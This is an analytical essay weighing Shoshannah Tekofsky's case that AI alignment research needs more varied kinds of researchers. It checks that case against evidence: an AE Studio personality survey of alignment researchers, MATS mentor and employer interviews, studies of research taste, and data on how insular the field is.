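When Tekofsky argued for different people, she mostly meant people with different training. In the naive hypotheses she wrote that the best way to get novel ideas was to bring in other disciplines, and she offered her own. In *United We Align* she proposed emailing five to ten distinguished researchers at Berkeley, asking each for an hour's interview about how their expertise might apply to alignment, and publishing the results. If that worked, she would approach the top 200 minds in the world. If 1 to 5 per cent of them switched to alignment,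 the field would gain two to ten researchers of genius.

Collecting unfamiliar ideas through interviews takes few resources, and she expected to know within about three months whether the approach could scale. Her reason for wanting the converts was different. She argued that general intelligence should make a Nobel laureate in one field a top researcher in any other, given enough time. This is an argument for recruiting people of high ability, and if it were right, 200 brilliant computer scientists would serve as well as 200 people from unrelated fields.

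The agenda also drops variety in another place. Tekofsky first suggested that a collective intelligence has at least three properties: size, the heterogeneity of its members and the connections between them. In the next sentence she renamed these quantity, quality and coordination. But quality means how good people are, not how much they differ. The experiments under "quality" would look for traits that successful researchers share, then select and train for them, which could easily make researchers more alike.

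Tekofsky came closest to an argument about temperament in a side remark among the naive hypotheses. She noted that political opinions correlate with personality, so perhaps optimists and pessimists about AI also differ in personality, and this might distort their predictions. If so, researchers with similar temperaments could share an error that none of them would notice. She raised this as a question and had no data. In *All of Shoshannah Tekofsky's Comments + Replies*, she later described missing differences in the way people read. She wrote that Dutch culture encourages people to believe everyone is essentially the same, and that she had absorbed this so well that she overlooked how differently she processed information from her peers.

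In 2022, the organiser of Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers at the company Conjecture, made a fuller case for variety. The organiser argued that the clues to a hard problem are scattered and that nobody can take in the whole problem. Each person simplifies it in a favourite way, which reveals some clues and hides others. The organiser called these habits "shapes of mind" and traced them to education, deep knowledge and past experience. John Wentworth, for instance, approaches alignment like a statistical physicist and Paul Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, so they see different things. Refine therefore looked for people unlike those already in the field, while another training programme, MATS, mainly looked for people who resembled its mentors.

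This supplies the missing step in Tekofsky's argument by explaining why ten different explorers should find more than ten similar ones. But it is still a metaphor, and it doesn't show which differences matter. One reader asked whether some kinds of mind have little to offer alignment, or face unusual obstacles in it. Another reader, interested in the same question, noted that a young field has an incentive not to discourage even its less promising researchers, since one of them might get lucky. This reader wrote that investors encourage startup founders for the same reason, even though founding a company may be a poor bet for the individual founder.

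## Does the evidence about alignment researchers support her?

The evidence supports Tekofsky only partly. Other people gathered it to learn what alignment researchers are like, what mentors value in beginners and whom organisations want to hire, not to test her claims. It gives some support to her view that the field explores too little and that people exaggerate how much rare intelligence alignment research takes. It shows much less about which traits lead to breakthroughs, because none of the studies compares researchers' traits with the quality of their research.

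### The AE Studio survey

The most direct data on temperament come from *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in May 2024 by AE Studio, a for-profit company that pursues what it considers neglected approaches to alignment. AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through a LessWrong post, and donated $40 to an AI safety organisation for each one with current grant funding. A companion survey covered about 250 people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

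Respondents answered a Big Five questionnaire and scales for moral values, risk-taking, self-control and willingness to wait for a larger reward. They then rated statements about the field twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought the community believed.

The alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. They scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but that difference wasn't significant. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) used the sample from the paper that validated the Big Five scales as their "general population". Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and 84 per cent were men. Young adults tend to report more negative emotion than older people, and men less than women, so a comparison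 with people of the same age and sex would be more informative.

If the neuroticism result is right, it gives some support to Tekofsky's proposed workshops on emotional resilience, since people who feel stress strongly have more to gain from them. Alignment researchers already seem to be high in openness, and so perhaps in the creativity she also wanted to train. But the survey doesn't measure how good they are at research. It comes closest by comparing leaders with everyone else. The 18 per cent of respondents who helped to lead an alignment organisation, about 22 people, included a cluster of extreme optimists, but optimism may help someone to run an organisation without improving their research.

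Tekofsky had also wondered whether optimists and pessimists about AI differ in personality. AE Studio trained a classifier to predict respondents' opinions about alignment from their trait scores, and it did better than chance. How much a person valued liberty was the most informative score for predicting support for a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development. The classifier's success fits her suspicion, but the individual links look weak. For example, less patient respondents were more favourable to theoretical work, but the correlation was only 0.19 (*p* = 0.03). A correlation of that size accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation, and a survey with this many questions will produce some such results by chance.

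### What researchers think their colleagues value

The survey also asked which single quality makes a person most effective. Respondents significantly overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much it valued work ethic, collaboration and people skills. The effective altruism sample overestimated the value placed on intelligence about 2.5-fold. AE Studio reports a smaller effect among alignment researchers, but in a separate write-up Berg and colleagues give the 2.5-fold figure for alignment researchers too.

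This resembles Tekofsky's complaint that people assume an unexplored idea must require an IQ of 200. But the result concerns what researchers value, which may not be what makes research succeed. Some respondents may also have given the more modest answer for themselves and assigned the blunter one to their colleagues.

More than 55 per cent of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, and respondents generally thought that current research covered the plausible approaches poorly. These opinions are the survey's clearest support for Tekofsky. AE Studio acknowledges that it has an interest in them because it works on neglected approaches itself. Even in a random sample of 125 people, a result of 55 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points.

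The sample wasn't random, either. One reader gave up on the survey because it was long and asked things they didn't care to answer. They expected the people who finished it to be mostly junior and less involved in the field, and thought many researchers would be reluctant to answer a little-known company. AE Studio replied that the form took about 15 minutes, that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding, that about 75 per cent had worked on alignment for more than a year, and that respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

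The reply shows that the respondents were mostly working researchers, but not that they were typical. About 60 per cent had been involved for less than two years, and a list of employers doesn't show how many people answered from each. The conscientiousness score is especially doubtful, because conscientious people are more likely to finish a long form. All the personality scores are also self-reports, which Tekofsky had once hoped games could replace.

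### What mentors noticed

Mentors can watch researchers at work. In early 2023, Akash published *qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*, a summary of interviews he did as a contractor for the MATS training programme with seven of its current or former mentors. He asked who the most promising participants had been, what made them stand out and what the others lacked.

The mentors valued people who stayed curious and energetic after their first ideas failed. When promising participants got stuck, they read related work, emailed people or found someone in the programme who could help. Mentors also wanted people who understood the AI safety problem concretely, had experience with machine learning and language models, and communicated concisely.

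Akash, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology, wondered whether he was prompting mentors to mention motivation, mental health and social skills. But mentors often put these in their top three even when he asked very open questions. He thought people could improve all the qualities on his list at least somewhat, and many of them a lot, because they can practise specific skills such as asking for help or leading a meeting with a supervisor. He had no before-and-after measurements to support this. In the comments, one researcher estimated that they had become about two standard deviations more relentless and motivated within a year. Another reader doubted that traditional teaching could improve such skills much.

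Several readers suspected mentors were avoiding the word "smarter". Akash answered that he had listened for polite substitutes, such as "better judgement" or "research taste", and had rarely heard them. But MATS had already selected its participants, so they probably varied less in intelligence than applicants did, and mentors would notice other differences more. A commenter who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years said they would almost always hire someone at the 90th percentile on two or three of the listed skills over an olympiad star no better than the 70th on those skills. But the commenter thought some theoretical areas probably need something like genius.

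The interviews are therefore consistent with Tekofsky's claim that nobody knows the properties of breakthrough researchers, because the mentors were describing who did well in a short training programme. Persistence probably helps with both junior work and breakthroughs, but other qualities may help with only one. For example, someone who asks for help early will finish a first project sooner, but may also stay closer to what the mentors already believe. The mentors also thought reading was undervalued, which is in tension with Tekofsky's advice to write down ideas before the literature shapes them.

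Even experienced researchers often disagree about which ideas are promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. At first, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Afterwards, researchers from different pairs agreed 68 per cent of the time on preferences they held with strong confidence. Some proposals may have been about equally good, which would lower agreement. But if experts can't agree on the best proposals, they will struggle to identify the traits of the people who write them. The improvement after discussion is mildly encouraging for Tekofsky's plan to help researchers think together, although some of it comes from leaving out the less confident judgements.

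### How narrow is the field?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field whose funders, employers and social circles overlap. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends and partners at neighbouring organisations. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team called Dovetail, found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The article is journalism and does not measure how researchers think. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the donors the article discusses.

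Some of this has practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors. Hiring mistakes are especially harmful when employers have so little time for supervision, so they rely on people they have worked with or on recommendations from colleagues they trust, which can exclude outsiders even when nobody intends it.

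Insularity also leads to duplicated work, which complicates Tekofsky's position. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep rediscovering existing methods. More contact with other disciplines would help, as she argued, but so would reading more of the earlier research.

Publication data also point to divisions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and found that technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less and to collaborate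 across disciplines less often.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 2,182 on AI safety. Three subfields accounted for 72 per cent of the safety papers, and only about 1 per cent studied people. Silva, a critic of the field, also notes that 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, but this isn't evidence of narrowness because those conferences supplied 97.5 per cent of the whole collection. The collection leaves out LessWrong, where alignment researchers publish much of their more speculative work.

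These studies measure researchers' topics, methods and working relationships, but not how differently the researchers think, which matters more for the argument that alignment needs different kinds of minds.

### The case for technical skill

Many employers have wanted something more ordinary than a new kind of mind. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other leading figures in AI safety for MATS. They sorted talent into three types: "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; "Connectors", who develop new research directions; and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Most organisations wanted Iterators, few wanted Connectors, and nearly all expected to need Amplifiers as they grew.

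Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and needed people who could work in an enormous codebase. Funders of independent research preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative ones. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

This is a serious objection to Tekofsky's advice. If capable experimenters are scarce and aspiring visionaries are plentiful, another beginner with naive hypotheses adds little. Experimenters are also easier to identify, because they leave a record of papers and code. The interviewees said that recognising a good Connector usually took weeks of conversation with several experts.

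But vacancies reflect the needs of existing organisations, which may differ from those of the field. Most small organisations formed around one Connector's vision and have little use for a second Connector. In its late 2025 interviews, MATS again found that employers preferred Iterators, but MATS thought that training people to set new agendas might be worth more to the field. It described research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

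The 2024 interviews also suggest that Tekofsky's aims of unusual ideas and close collaboration may conflict, because few people may be good at both. Several people hiring for growing organisations had noticed that candidates with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. But employers could see this pattern even if the two qualities were unrelated in general, because people weak in both rarely become candidates.

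AI may change which of these qualities are scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave eight open-ended machine learning problems to AI models and 24 human experts, who chose experiments for a separate AI coder to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Human skill at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem may therefore become less valuable. But the benchmark supplied the problems, so it didn't test whether anyone could pick one worth solving. The models also had a clear score to aim for, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. None of the final submissions from models or humans counted as "invented", meaning that some essential part was new to the literature, so the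 benchmark doesn't show that people keep an advantage in originality. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. If they are right, employers will increasingly want the kind of researcher whose properties Tekofsky said nobody knew.
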